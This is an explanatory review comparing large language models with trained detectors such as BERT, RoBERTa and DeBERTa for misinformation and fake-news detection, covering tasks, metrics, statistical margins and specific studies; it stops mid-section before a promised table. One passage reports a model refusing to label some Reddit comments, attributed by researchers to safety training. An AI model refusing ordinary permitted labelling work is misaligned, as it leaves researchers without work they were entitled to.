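# Large language models and earlier systems for detecting misinformation: the evidence on which performs better

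## The task, the systems compared and the disagreement

Misinformation detection means deciding automatically whether a text is false or misleading. The reason to automate it is volume. Professional fact-checkers cannot deal with the problem alone, as He, Cheng and colleagues note in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026). For years, researchers used trained detectors, which are programs fitted to hundreds or thousands of texts that people had already labelled. Large language models (LLMs), the generative systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not need this fitting. A user describes the task in a written instruction and gets a verdict back.

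In 2023, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues argued in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already detect misinformation better than earlier systems. Some later studies agree and others find the reverse. The disagreement is partly about LLMs themselves, but it also arises because the studies set different tasks, compare different kinds of system and use different scores.

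### Two tasks under one name

Fake-news classification means labelling a whole article or post as fake or real, usually from its text alone. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2021) is a typical case. Its corpus contains about 80,000 articles, averaging some 640 words each. The fake ones come from outlets such as The Onion and Natural News, and the real ones from outlets such as Reuters and the New York Times. Because the label depends on the outlet, an accurate report in Natural News would still count as fake.

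Claim verification means judging a single statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), this three-way scheme became standard with FEVER, a dataset of claims that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia sentences. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence (*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, 2026).

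He and colleagues collected a claim from December 2025 that said, roughly, that a town in England cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough did call off its display in 2022, over fears of distressing a visiting walrus, and the BBC reported it. A checker couldn't tell this from the wording of the claim, which if anything makes it sound invented. The checker has to know about Scarborough or find the BBC's report.

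A detector can often sort articles of several hundred words by their tone, vocabulary and choice of subject, without any knowledge of the events. A one-sentence claim offers much less of that material, so the detector has to rely more on knowledge and evidence. This is the main reason why a result on one task need not hold for the other, and a system could be excellent at sorting articles but close to useless at judging claims.

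Fact-checking systems and fake-news classifiers also differ in the labels they can give. When evidence is missing, most fact-checking systems label the claim unverifiable. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) points out that this limits their use on breaking news, where authoritative sources often do not exist yet. A fake-news classifier must choose between fake and real, and it may choose correctly based on writing style.

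A few lines of instruction can change the task an LLM is given. The prompts in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) all ask whether an article is real or fake, but one first tells the model to list the article's specific factual claims and then assess only those. This is meant to keep the model from judging the article as a whole by its genre or writing style.

Studies do not always separate claim verification from fake-news detection. LIAR, a widely used set of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated on a six-point scale, seems suited to claim verification. But Khan and colleagues merge its six ratings into "fake" and "real" and use it as a fake-news dataset, without giving the models any evidence. Many others do the same, so the words "fake news" in a paper's title do not reliably indicate what its models had to do.

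### How each kind of system reaches a verdict

The simplest trained detectors count words. The usual recipe is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) followed by logistic regression, one of the baselines that Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) include in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*. In its basic form, TF-IDF gives each word *w* in an article the value

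x(w) = (times *w* occurs in the article) × log(number of articles ÷ number of articles containing *w*)

A word that occurs in every article gets log 1, which is zero, and drops out. A word that is frequent here and rare elsewhere gets a high value. Logistic regression then multiplies each value by a weight β(w), adds everything up together with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

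P(fake) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + Σ β(w)·x(w)))

Training finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. A word more common in the fake articles tends to get a positive weight, which moves the verdict towards "fake" wherever the word appears. The finished detector is a list of words, each with a weight. It ignores word order and contains no facts about the world.

Fine-tuned encoders are a large improvement on this. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are neural networks that first learn general language patterns from large amounts of unlabelled text, for instance by filling in hidden words. They represent each word using the words on both sides of it, so "the vaccine is not dangerous" and "the vaccine is dangerous" get different representations. Researchers then add a small classifying layer and train the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, for example,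 Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) hold back 15% of the labelled texts, train for up to ten passes over the rest, and stop early if the score on the held-back texts no longer improves. The resulting model does only that task and returns a label, or a probability for each label, with no explanation. These models are also small by current standards. The base version of RoBERTa has 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while even a "small" LLM has several billion.

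Other detectors, which *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) calls network-based approaches, look for the abnormal patterns of publication and sharing that are characteristic of rumours. A common design is a graph neural network. It represents posts and users as points and shares or replies as links, updates each point with information from its neighbours over several rounds, and classifies the combined result. Such a model can flag a post whose wording is unremarkable, but only after some spreading has happened. These models hardly figure in the dispute over LLMs, because Dell'Oglio and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, restrict their comparisons to text. "Earlier systems" in these studies mostly means earlier text systems.

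Retrieve-then-compare pipelines are used for claim verification. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes the standard sequence as finding a statement worth checking, retrieving relevant text and assigning a label. The comparison is a task called natural language inference, in which a model classifies one passage as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither.

Another claim in He and colleagues' collection is that UK residents over 60 can claim a free lifetime exemption from the television licence. A search might find a passage saying that free licences go to households with someone over 75 who receives Pension Credit, a state benefit. That passage contradicts the claim, so the pipeline returns "refuted". If the search found only a history of the BBC, the right output would be "not enough evidence", even though the claim is false. He and colleagues cite earlier work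 showing that the retrieval stage largely determines how well such systems perform.

LLMs can enter the contest in at least four ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating these as one.

- **Zero-shot.** The model gets an instruction and the text, with no worked examples. Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate a statement's truthfulness from 0 to 100 and to return only the number. They then had to turn the number into a verdict, either by splitting the scale at 50 or by picking the cut-off that worked best on a set of labelled claims. The second option already borrows a little from the labelled data. Another of their prompts let the model return 0.5 when it was uncertain or the statement lacked context.
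- **Few-shot.** The prompt also contains a handful of labelled examples. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the examples influence only that one answer. Researchers may add a codebook, meaning written definitions and rules for borderline cases, or ask for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict (chain-of-thought).
- **Fine-tuned.** Researchers train the LLM further on labelled examples, much as they would train BERT.
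- **With web search.** The LLM runs its own retrieval. In DEFAME, a system that several recent studies build on, the model plans a search, reads what comes back, updates its record of the case and searches again if it needs to, before it writes a verdict and a justification.

Without search, an LLM has to rely on the wording of the text and what it learned in training. That knowledge can be extensive and can include the answer to the test question.

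The phrase "LLMs against trained detectors" is somewhat misleading, because a fine-tuned LLM is both. A study may show that fine-tuning works better than prompting without showing that older models work better than newer ones.

### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

Suppose a test contains 100 claims, of which 68 are false and 32 true, and a system returns "false" every time.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, here 68%. Recall is specific to one class: of all the claims that belong to it, how many did the system find? For false claims the recall is 100%, for true claims zero. Precision runs the other way: of all the times the system returned a given verdict, how often was it right? For "false" that is 68%. The F1 score combines the two:

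F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the false class this gives 2 × 0.68 × 1 ÷ 1.68, or about 0.81. For the true class, where the system found nothing, F1 is 0 by convention. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, (0.81 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.40. Because the rare class counts as much as the common one, a system that has learned nothing scores much worse on macro-F1 than on accuracy.

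The proportions are realistic. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses one set of 2,554 claims, of which fact-checkers had refuted 1,735. A system that labelled every claim in that set "refuted" would have an accuracy of 0.679 and a macro-F1 of 0.405.

If a second system, given the same 100 claims, correctly identifies 52 of the 68 false claims and 16 of the 32 true ones, its accuracy is also 68%. The two systems would therefore look equal if only accuracy were reported. But the second system's F1 is 0.76 for the false class and 0.50 for the true class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.63.

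Some papers report a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. The system that always answers "false" would get 0.55 on that measure. Macro-F1 also depends on the number of labels. If the test had a third label, the same 0.81 would be averaged with two zeros, and macro-F1 would fall to 0.27. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers all call them "F1".

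### Three positions

Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, hold that LLMs are already the strongest detectors and that published comparisons "may even still be underestimating the dominance of LLMs in this domain". Their reason is that an LLM can reason validly and still miss the dataset's label, so a score based on labels alone is a lower bound on its performance. (Pelrine is an author here too, so this is in part a continuation of the 2023 argument.)

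One of their examples is the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place". The LLM responded roughly that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and the scoring counted this as an error. The complaint is fair, but giving credit for such answers favors LLMs, because a fine-tuned encoder that misclassifies the same badly worded claim produces no explanation that could earn it credit.

Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, take the opposite view of what to use in practice. They argue that training on labelled examples, where they exist, is "generally the most reliable way to optimize performance", and they recommend fine-tuning even a smaller model over prompting a larger one. Lee and colleagues also conclude that "task-specific fine-tuning remains the more reliable choice".

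Both conclusions have limits. Maggini and colleagues prompted only small open models, excluding closed ones such as Claude because of cost and reproducibility, and the models they fine-tuned include LLMs. Lee and colleagues did test commercial LLMs, but on the related task of sorting Reddit comments by whether the commenter believes a claim already known to be false, corrects it, or does neither. The systems did not have to decide whether the claim was true.

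Lu and Setiawan argue that benchmarks reward hindsight, because a model may have memorised how a story ended or may retrieve pages that appeared after the claim. They say fact-checkers "should be judged on what they could have known at claim time". He and colleagues add that a model's prior knowledge can inflate scores and change which model ranks first, even on newly published claims, since many of these depend on old facts.

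Lu and Setiawan illustrate the point with the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts repeating it in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, after the hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A model tested on that claim today may base its answer on evidence available to a fact-checker in April 2020 or on later information from its training data, and a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish the two.

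This objection conflicts with the first position, since it suggests that label-based scores overstate how well LLMs perform, while Thibault and colleagues think they understate it. Both could be right about different test items, because an LLM's score can be unfairly lowered by a badly worded claim and unfairly raised by a famous one. The objection also doesn't establish that trained detectors are better. He and colleagues compare LLMs with one another, and Lu and Setiawan build their own trained detector on top of an LLM, so neither study compares an LLM with a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa.

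## Head-to-head tests on the same dataset

Researchers usually compare the two kinds of system by training a detector on most of a labelled dataset and testing both systems on the rest. The detector has therefore learned from texts with the same sources and labelling rules as the test texts, whereas a prompted LLM has seen a few examples at most. Since 2023, some of these tests have favoured LLMs and others have favoured trained detectors. These results contradict each other less than it seems, because some of the reported leads are too small to mean much and others come from comparison with a weak system.

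### Short political statements

Much of Pelrine and colleagues' evidence for GPT-4 comes from LIAR, a dataset of about 12,800 statements rated by PolitiFact. They merged the six ratings into two, counting "half true" and everything above it as true, and tested on 1,267 statements. Of these, 714 count as true, so always answering "true" would give an accuracy of 56.4%, and the systems they tested did not score much higher.

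| System | Accuracy on LIAR, two labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Best earlier published result | 62 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 63.5 |
| GPT-4, 0–100 score split at 50 | 64.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 65.0 |
| GPT-4, asked for 0 or 1 | 66.5 |
| ConvBERT (a variant of BERT), fine-tuned | 66.7 |
| GPT-4, 0–100 score with a tuned cut-off | 68.2 |

GPT-4 is at the top, but only with the tuned cut-off (71). Its lead over ConvBERT is 1.5 points. Whether that means anything depends on how much the scores would move if PolitiFact had happened to check a different 1,267 statements. For an accuracy *p* on *n* items, the standard error is

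SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

GPT-4's score has a standard error of √(0.682 × 0.318 ÷ 1,267) = 0.013, or 1.3 points, and ConvBERT's is almost the same. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 1.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.6 points, either side of GPT-4's 1.5-point lead. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4 being anywhere from 2 points worse to 5 points better than ConvBERT.

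The lead over the best published result, 62%, is 6.2 points. If that result came from a test set of similar size, the same calculation gives a margin of error of 3.7 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Treating the scores as independent is a simplification, because both systems judged the same statements. A more exact method counts only the statements that just one system got right. Pelrine and colleagues publish those counts for GPT-4 and RoBERTa-large, leaving out 69 statements that GPT-4 declined to rate. GPT-4 alone was right on 241 and RoBERTa-large alone on 174. The paper attributes these counts to the version of GPT-4 with the cut-off at 50, but a lead of 67 fits only the tuned version's scores. The standard error of the difference is roughly √(241 + 174), or 20 statements, so the lead is more than three standard errors, and GPT-4 with a tuned cut-off really was better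 than that particular RoBERTa. If GPT-4 disagreed with ConvBERT about as often, the margin of error for that comparison would shrink from 3.6 points to about 3.2, still well above the lead of 1.5 points.

GPT-4's answers vary from run to run, and its average over ten repeats at the same settings was 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2%. That average is 0.7 points ahead of ConvBERT. But ConvBERT was the best of ten fine-tuned networks, and picking the best after seeing the test scores slightly overstates its accuracy. With the original six ratings, DeBERTa led GPT-4 by 29.9% to 28.1%, a gap that is also within sampling error.

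The result that holds up is GPT-4's lead over earlier published results, but those results were weak. The 62% comes from Khan and colleagues' 2021 benchmark, and a 2022 paper matches it. Nine of the ten networks that Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned beat that figure, seven of them trained on a single modest graphics card, with default settings and two passes over the data. Plain BERT, which dates from 2018, improves on the 62% by about half as much as GPT-4 does.

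*Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with the first study, also shows that the choice of comparison model matters. On LIAR, it reports 68.5% for GPT-3.5, 66.3% for GPT-4 and 61.5% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. GPT-3.5 leads RoBERTa-large by 7 points, but it would lead the earlier paper's ConvBERT by less than 2. The two Llama 2 models in the same test, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, scored about 50%, which is worse than always answering "true". The LLM advantage in this test is therefore limited to OpenAI's models and to one trained detector.

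The clearest win for LLMs on the same test data also comes from Yu and colleagues, who used CT-FAN-22, a collection of news articles from many fact-checking sites, with 900 for training and 612 for testing. After training on this collection, RoBERTa-large reached a macro-F1 of only 21.6, against 43.7 for GPT-3.5 and 42.0 for GPT-4, even though the scoring counted every article with the vague label "other" as an error for the LLMs. The best entry in the original competition scored 33.9, which is higher than RoBERTa-large but still below both GPT models.

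Yu and colleagues think RoBERTa did poorly on CT-FAN-22 because the articles are so varied. CT-FAN-22 draws on fifteen fact-checking sites, while LIAR draws on one. In support, they report that RoBERTa did slightly better on CT-FAN-22 after training on LIAR than after training on CT-FAN-22 itself. The small training set may also have contributed, though other encoders performed adequately with less training data in the ten-dataset comparison below.

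### News articles

Hu, Sheng and colleagues, in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2024, found the reverse. They used Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media news, and GossipCop, a set of English entertainment news. They removed duplicates and split the data by date, so that BERT could not profit from near-copies or from later coverage of the same story. GPT-3.5 got four kinds of prompt. These are the macro-F1 scores:

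| System | Weibo21 (Chinese) | GossipCop (English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with step-by-step reasoning | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples with reasoning | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |

BERT scores higher in every comparison. Its lead over the best prompt on Weibo21 is 2.8 points, which is borderline because it is only around two standard errors on a test set of 1,951 items. Its lead on the English dataset is 6.3 points and looks more reliable, although the test set has only 234 fake articles.

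To find out why GPT-3.5 lost, Hu and colleagues read 500 of its explanations from each dataset and sorted them by the kind of argument. Most dealt with the wording of the article or with common sense, for instance that an official with six wives and nine properties is hard to believe. About a fifth appealed to facts, and on those articles GPT-3.5 did worse than on the rest. One fake item announced that a party congress had just lowered the marriage age to 18. GPT-3.5 judged it real, on the ground that Chinese law already allowed marriage at 18. (The legal ages are 22 for men and 20 for women.)

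The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 produces useful reasons but cannot select and weigh them. Their evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. When they told the model to reason from common sense alone, its score rose from 0.666 to 0.698 on GossipCop, which fits their conclusion, but only from 0.677 to 0.678 on Weibo21. They also took a majority vote of BERT and two versions of GPT-3.5, one reasoning from wording and one from common sense. The vote did worse than BERT alone on both datasets.

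An "oracle" vote, which counts an article as correct if BERT or either version of GPT-3.5 got it right, reached 0.908 on Weibo21. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the models could gain from each other, but the measure is so generous that replacing both versions of GPT-3.5 with coin tosses would raise the score. BERT is wrong on about a quarter of the articles, and both coins would be wrong on only a quarter of those, for a score of around 0.94.

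The hybrid built by Hu and colleagues is a better argument for combining the models. One BERT encodes the article, and a second encodes two explanations by GPT-3.5, one about wording and one about common sense. Attention layers pass information in both directions between the article and the explanations. The network learns to predict which verdict each explanation supports and how useful it is for judging the article. It then weights the explanations by their estimated usefulness and makes the final decision itself. Hu and colleagues report that the hybrid outperforms BERT alone, GPT-3.5 alone and earlier combinations. They also trained a version that imitates the hybrid but doesn't need an LLM at run time.

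In *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested the hybrid on three other text datasets. Its accuracy was higher than that of a BERT-based classifier on all three, by 4.3, 3.6 and 0.7 points. Its macro-F1 was higher on two of them but lower on the third, at 50.2 compared with 55.8.

The same study tested GPT-3.5 and four open LLMs of about 7 billion parameters without further training, and concluded that with a good prompt they perform comparably to trained models on text. That conclusion is based mainly on accuracy. On FakeNewsNet, which combines political and celebrity news, the most accurate LLM, Mistral-7B, scored 83.6%, against 83.2% for EANN, a neural detector trained on the dataset. But Mistral's macro-F1 was 50.4, against 75.5 for EANN, apparently because it gave most articles the more common label. No LLM had a macro-F1 above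 63.0 on this dataset. The trained detectors also did clearly better on LTCR, a set of Chinese rumours, with a macro-F1 of 94.2 against 85.8 for the LLMs.

The LLMs did better by macro-F1 on the third dataset, FND23, which consists of headlines from fact-checking sites. Nearly nine tenths of the headlines have the same label. EANN had an accuracy of 89.2% but a macro-F1 of 47.3, about what a system would get by always returning the common label. Mistral-7B reached a macro-F1 of 61.7 and the BERT-based classifier 55.8. The LLMs did worse on the other two datasets, so the results are less even than "comparable" implies.

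All these LLMs are old. *MRAFnd* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer one, GPT-4o, zero-shot on the text of two of the same collections, and reports a macro-F1 of 0.783 on Weibo21 and 0.650 on GossipCop. The Weibo21 score is higher than Hu and colleagues' score for BERT, and the GossipCop score is much lower. However, the two studies may not have used the same test items, since Zhang and colleagues needed articles with images for their own system, and they did not run a trained detector alongside GPT-4o. The scores therefore don't establish that a newer LLM has overtaken BERT on Chinese news but not on English gossip.

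### Posts with their replies

Chen and colleagues are unusual in testing whether LLMs can use the thread of replies to a social media rumour. On five datasets of posts from Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, they compared LLMs with Bi-GCN, a trained graph neural network that passes information along the reply tree both away from the original post and back towards it. The LLMs received the same tree as text, either in ordinary sentences or as a formal list of nodes and links.

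On each dataset, Bi-GCN's accuracy was 13 to 23 points higher than the best that any LLM reached with any prompt. Adding the replies to the prompt often improved the LLMs' accuracy, but describing who had replied to whom usually did not. On one Weibo dataset, where Bi-GCN's accuracy was 93%, the Chinese model Qwen reached 48% with the post alone, 80% with the replies added, and 72% when the prompt also described who had replied to whom.

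A limit on input length explains part of this result. The average thread in one of the Twitter datasets is about 79,000 tokens (word pieces) long, but one of the LLMs could take in only 4,096, so Chen and colleagues had to cut off most of the thread. Many later LLMs accept far longer inputs, and the result may not hold for them.

Lack of training also handicapped the LLMs. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on each dataset, beat the graph network Bi-GCN by 87.8% to 81.5% on PHEME5, a set of Twitter rumours about five breaking news events. It lost on the other four datasets, narrowly on one and by 24 points on another, and did worst where there was little training data. An LLM can evidently learn to read a thread, but Bi-GCN learned much more from small datasets.

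### Labels from GPT-4 and a test without a rival

In most of these studies the LLM gets no training and the encoder does, so the results mix up the type of model with the amount of help it received. Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned both. On their 10,000 news articles from 2023, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 89.7, BERT 85.2, Mistral-7B 80.2 and Llama 2 7B 77.4. Without fine-tuning, Mistral scored 55.0 with no examples and 66.1 with five. Training therefore closed most of the gap between Mistral and RoBERTa, and the 9 points that remained are well beyond sampling error. (One sentence in the paper states that the LLMs outperformed the BERT-like models. The paper's own table and abstract show the opposite.)

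The difficulty is that GPT-4 Turbo labelled every article as real or fake from its title and text, after seeing two examples. Eight people then reviewed the labels. Their agreement was about 72%. Reviewing a label is easier than assigning one from scratch, and a plausible label from GPT-4 may have swayed them. RoBERTa therefore learned, at least in part, to predict GPT-4's labels. The comparison between RoBERTa and Mistral is still valid, since both had to learn the same thing. But the dataset can't show that a trained detector is better than GPT-4, because GPT-4 supplied most of the labels.

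Raza and colleagues also ran the models on 10,000 articles from NELA-GT, a corpus that labels each article by the rating of its news outlet. The models ranked in the same order, with RoBERTa at 83.6 and Mistral at 73.7. The fine-tuned models all scored lower than they had on the GPT-4 labels, which Raza and colleagues take as evidence that the GPT-4 labels are more accurate. It may only mean that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict from the text than an outlet's rating is.

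At the other extreme, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Detecting Fake News* (Koka, Vuong and Kataria, 2024) reports almost perfect scores for six LLMs on 15 real and 15 fake articles from a public collection. Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large got all 30 right, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 got 29, and the two small models got 28 and 27. The authors acknowledge that 30 articles are few. Even a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true accuracy as low as 88%.

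Koka and colleagues did not include a trained detector in their test, which is a more serious limitation than the sample size. Judging from the rows they print, their articles come from the Isot dataset, in which genuine articles typically open with a city and the word "Reuters". Logistic regression on word counts scores 0.99 on Isot, so Claude's perfect result is about what a very simple detector can achieve on the same material.

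### Ten datasets under one protocol

That figure for Isot comes from Dell'Oglio and colleagues, whose 2026 study is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers twelve methods and ten English datasets, with all labels reduced to "fake" and "real". Eleven of the methods were used in the same-dataset tests, including three open LLMs that were run both with and without examples. The researchers tuned each trained model's settings once per dataset and chose each LLM's prompt from three options. The strongest LLM was Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model with 32 billion parameters, run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

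DeBERTa came first or tied for first on six datasets and had the best average. Few-shot Qwen3-32B, the best of the LLMs tested, trailed it by an average of 0.086 in F1 (standard error 0.028). The F1 scores below are ordered from DeBERTa's largest lead over Qwen to its only loss.

| Dataset | Content | Word counts with logistic regression | DeBERTa | Qwen3-32B, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horne | Political news; satire counts as real | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
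| FakeVsSatire | Political fakes and satire; satire counts as real | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Isot | General news | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Infodemic | Posts about Covid-19 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Politifact | Political articles | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity news | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Cidii | Islamic issues | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Political statements | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
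| Fakes | War in Syria | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| NDF | Notre-Dame fire | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Three datasets produce about 70% of DeBERTa's total lead, and two of them label satire as "real". An LLM that labels a satirical article fake is marked wrong on those two, though its answer is defensible, whereas DeBERTa was trained on enough examples to learn the convention. On the other seven datasets, the average gap is only 0.036. There is practically no gap on LIAR-PLUS, an expanded version of LIAR, just as there was none between GPT-4 and ConvBERT.

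Qwen's win on the Notre-Dame set is also weak evidence that it performs better. The test used a fifth of the set's 554 texts, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.87 comes to five or six texts, or a little over one standard error.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues checked the overall ranking with two standard tests. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The Nemenyi test then compares the methods pair by pair, with a stricter threshold because there are so many pairs. DeBERTa ranked significantly higher than naive Bayes (another word-count method), three older neural networks and the weakest LLM, Zephyr-7B. It did not rank significantly higher than Qwen3-32B or Llama3-8B.

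This does not show that Qwen is as good as DeBERTa. With fourteen entries and only ten datasets, the Nemenyi test finds a significant difference between two methods only if their average ranks are about six places apart, and it ignores the size of each win. Taken alone, a gap of 0.086 with a standard error of 0.028 is fairly good evidence that DeBERTa is better on datasets like these, but weaker evidence that the difference is large.

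In a further experiment with less training data, the researchers drew 100 fake and 100 real texts from each dataset, trained every detector once on the combined 2,000, and tested on the rest. DeBERTa still came first overall. On a balanced test set drawn from all ten sources, it scored 0.73, BERT 0.69 and the better version of Qwen 0.66. Averaged over the separate datasets, DeBERTa's lead over zero-shot Qwen was 0.07, compared with 0.10 when it had each dataset's full training set. A trained detector evidently doesn't need thousands of labelled texts per source. About 200 training articles had been enough for an F1 of 0.95 on Horne, so the 900 articles of CT-FAN-22 were probably not too few in themselves. This makes Yu and colleagues' explanation that they were too varied more plausible.

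### Where the trained detectors get their advantage

When the training and test texts come from the same source, a fine-tuned encoder usually beats a prompted LLM on news articles, at least for the LLM generations in these studies. On short political statements the two are about level. This may be because much of the score on these tests doesn't depend on knowing whether a story is true. In the table above, logistic regression on word counts averages 0.757 over the ten datasets, slightly higher than few-shot Qwen3-32B at 0.746.

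Yu and colleagues tested models on a related task, guessing which Canadian party a Twitter user supported. RoBERTa scored 82.3 and GPT-3.5 scored 75.4. A political scientist then judged the same tweets for 180 users on whom the two models disagreed. The expert's answers agreed moderately with GPT-3.5's (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all with RoBERTa's (0.07). RoBERTa was right more often overall, but apparently by using patterns that an informed reader would miss or consider irrelevant, such as which of two election hashtags a group preferred.

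A model trained on LIAR can rely on repeated statements. For example, the test set includes the statement that the National Labor Relations Board told Boeing it can't build a factory in a non-union state, and the training set contains almost the same sentence with its label. Pelrine and colleagues found that the statements only RoBERTa got right were, on average, closer to something in the training data than those only GPT-4 got right.

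The advantage is still useful to someone who has to sort a steady stream of similar posts from known sources, where such patterns can help. Yu and colleagues recommend RoBERTa for narrow, stable jobs like spotting one known false story. They also estimate that processing 1,000 texts for another classification task cost $13.50 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and less than a cent with RoBERTa. But a test on data that matches the training data cannot show how much of the score would remain if the source or topic changed.

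RoBERTa had seen near-copies of some of the test statements during training. GPT-4 may also have seen PolitiFact's verdicts on the statements in LIAR, because the statements date from 2007 to 2016 and the verdicts are public.

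## Experiments that vary the prompt, the model and the training

Some experiments keep the test fixed and change one condition, such as the wording of the labels, to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the help it received. In several of them, a small change determines which system performs best.

### Cut-offs

In the test by Pelrine and colleagues on LIAR, raising the cut-off between false and true on GPT-4's 100-point scale from 50 to 71 was alone enough to move the model from just behind fine-tuned BERT to first place. The higher cut-off helped because PolitiFact had placed most of the statements that GPT-4 rated from 50 to 70 in the lower half of its own scale.

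Training a detector automatically adjusts where it divides "fake" from "real". In logistic regression, the constant *b* shifts every verdict towards one or the other, and training sets it to suit the labels. The classifying layer of a fine-tuned encoder contains similar constants. Splitting an LLM's ratings at 50 therefore leaves out an adjustment that trained detectors always have. Choosing a cut-off for the LLM also takes far fewer labelled examples than fitting a network, but a cut-off that suits PolitiFact may not suit another fact-checker.

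### The wording of the labels

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the label wording. Their task concerns reactions to a claim rather than its truth, so the results mainly show how much an LLM's score can depend on how researchers describe the categories.

The test used 900 Reddit comments, 300 on each of three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. The claims were that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that Kilmar García's knuckle tattoos prove he belonged to the gang MS-13. A third of the comments on each claim express belief, a third correct the claim, and a third do neither. The LLMs first had to choose between "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". Claude Haiku 4.5 did best of the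 LLMs, with a macro-F1 of 0.50, but fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.62. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than Haiku, scored 0.42.

The researchers then offered six narrower labels for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water story, and converted the answers back to the original three categories. This raised BART-MNLI's macro-F1 on the water comments from 0.31 to 0.54, and Sonnet gained even more. BART-MNLI is an older language-inference model, which this report does not count as an LLM.

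| Claim | Sonnet 4.6, generic labels | Sonnet 4.6, specific labels | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| California water | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Bleach | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Tattoos | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

With the narrower labels, RoBERTa's average lead over Sonnet shrinks from 0.21 to 0.05. The second result slightly overstates Sonnet's performance, because the researchers derived those labels from the same annotated comments they used for testing.

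The generic labels lacked information needed to classify the comments. The annotation rules counted anger at billionaires as belief in the water claim, and ridicule as belief in the bleach claim. A reader would not necessarily conclude that a joke about Trump and bleach "spreads misinformation". The prompt also contained only the labels and the comment, so the model had to infer which claim the comment was about. RoBERTa could learn these conventions from 240 labelled comments per claim.

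Lee and colleagues have a different explanation for Sonnet's low score. They think its safety training makes it less likely to label a comment as misinformation, and they point out that it refused to label some comments at all. But it refused only 5 of the 900, which an older Claude model then labelled. Five comments can change accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, while Sonnet's macro-F1 was 8 points below Haiku's. Safety training may still have affected the labels Sonnet did give. The experiment can't show whether it did, because the narrower labels both explain the categories better and avoid calling a comment misinformation.

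### Prompting against fine-tuning

Maggini and colleagues varied the prompt and the training across ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Three of the datasets contain fake news, and the others cover hyperpartisan news, political leaning and harmful tweets. The prompted models were all small open ones: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. Each model was given five kinds of prompt: a short instruction, the instruction with an expert's definition, a codebook, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and labelled examples. The fake-news codebook listed ten things to check, including sources, tone and signs of satire.

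Fine-tuning an LLM beat prompting it in 28 of 33 comparisons. These are the F1 scores for fake news, where each prompting row gives the best result from any of the three models:

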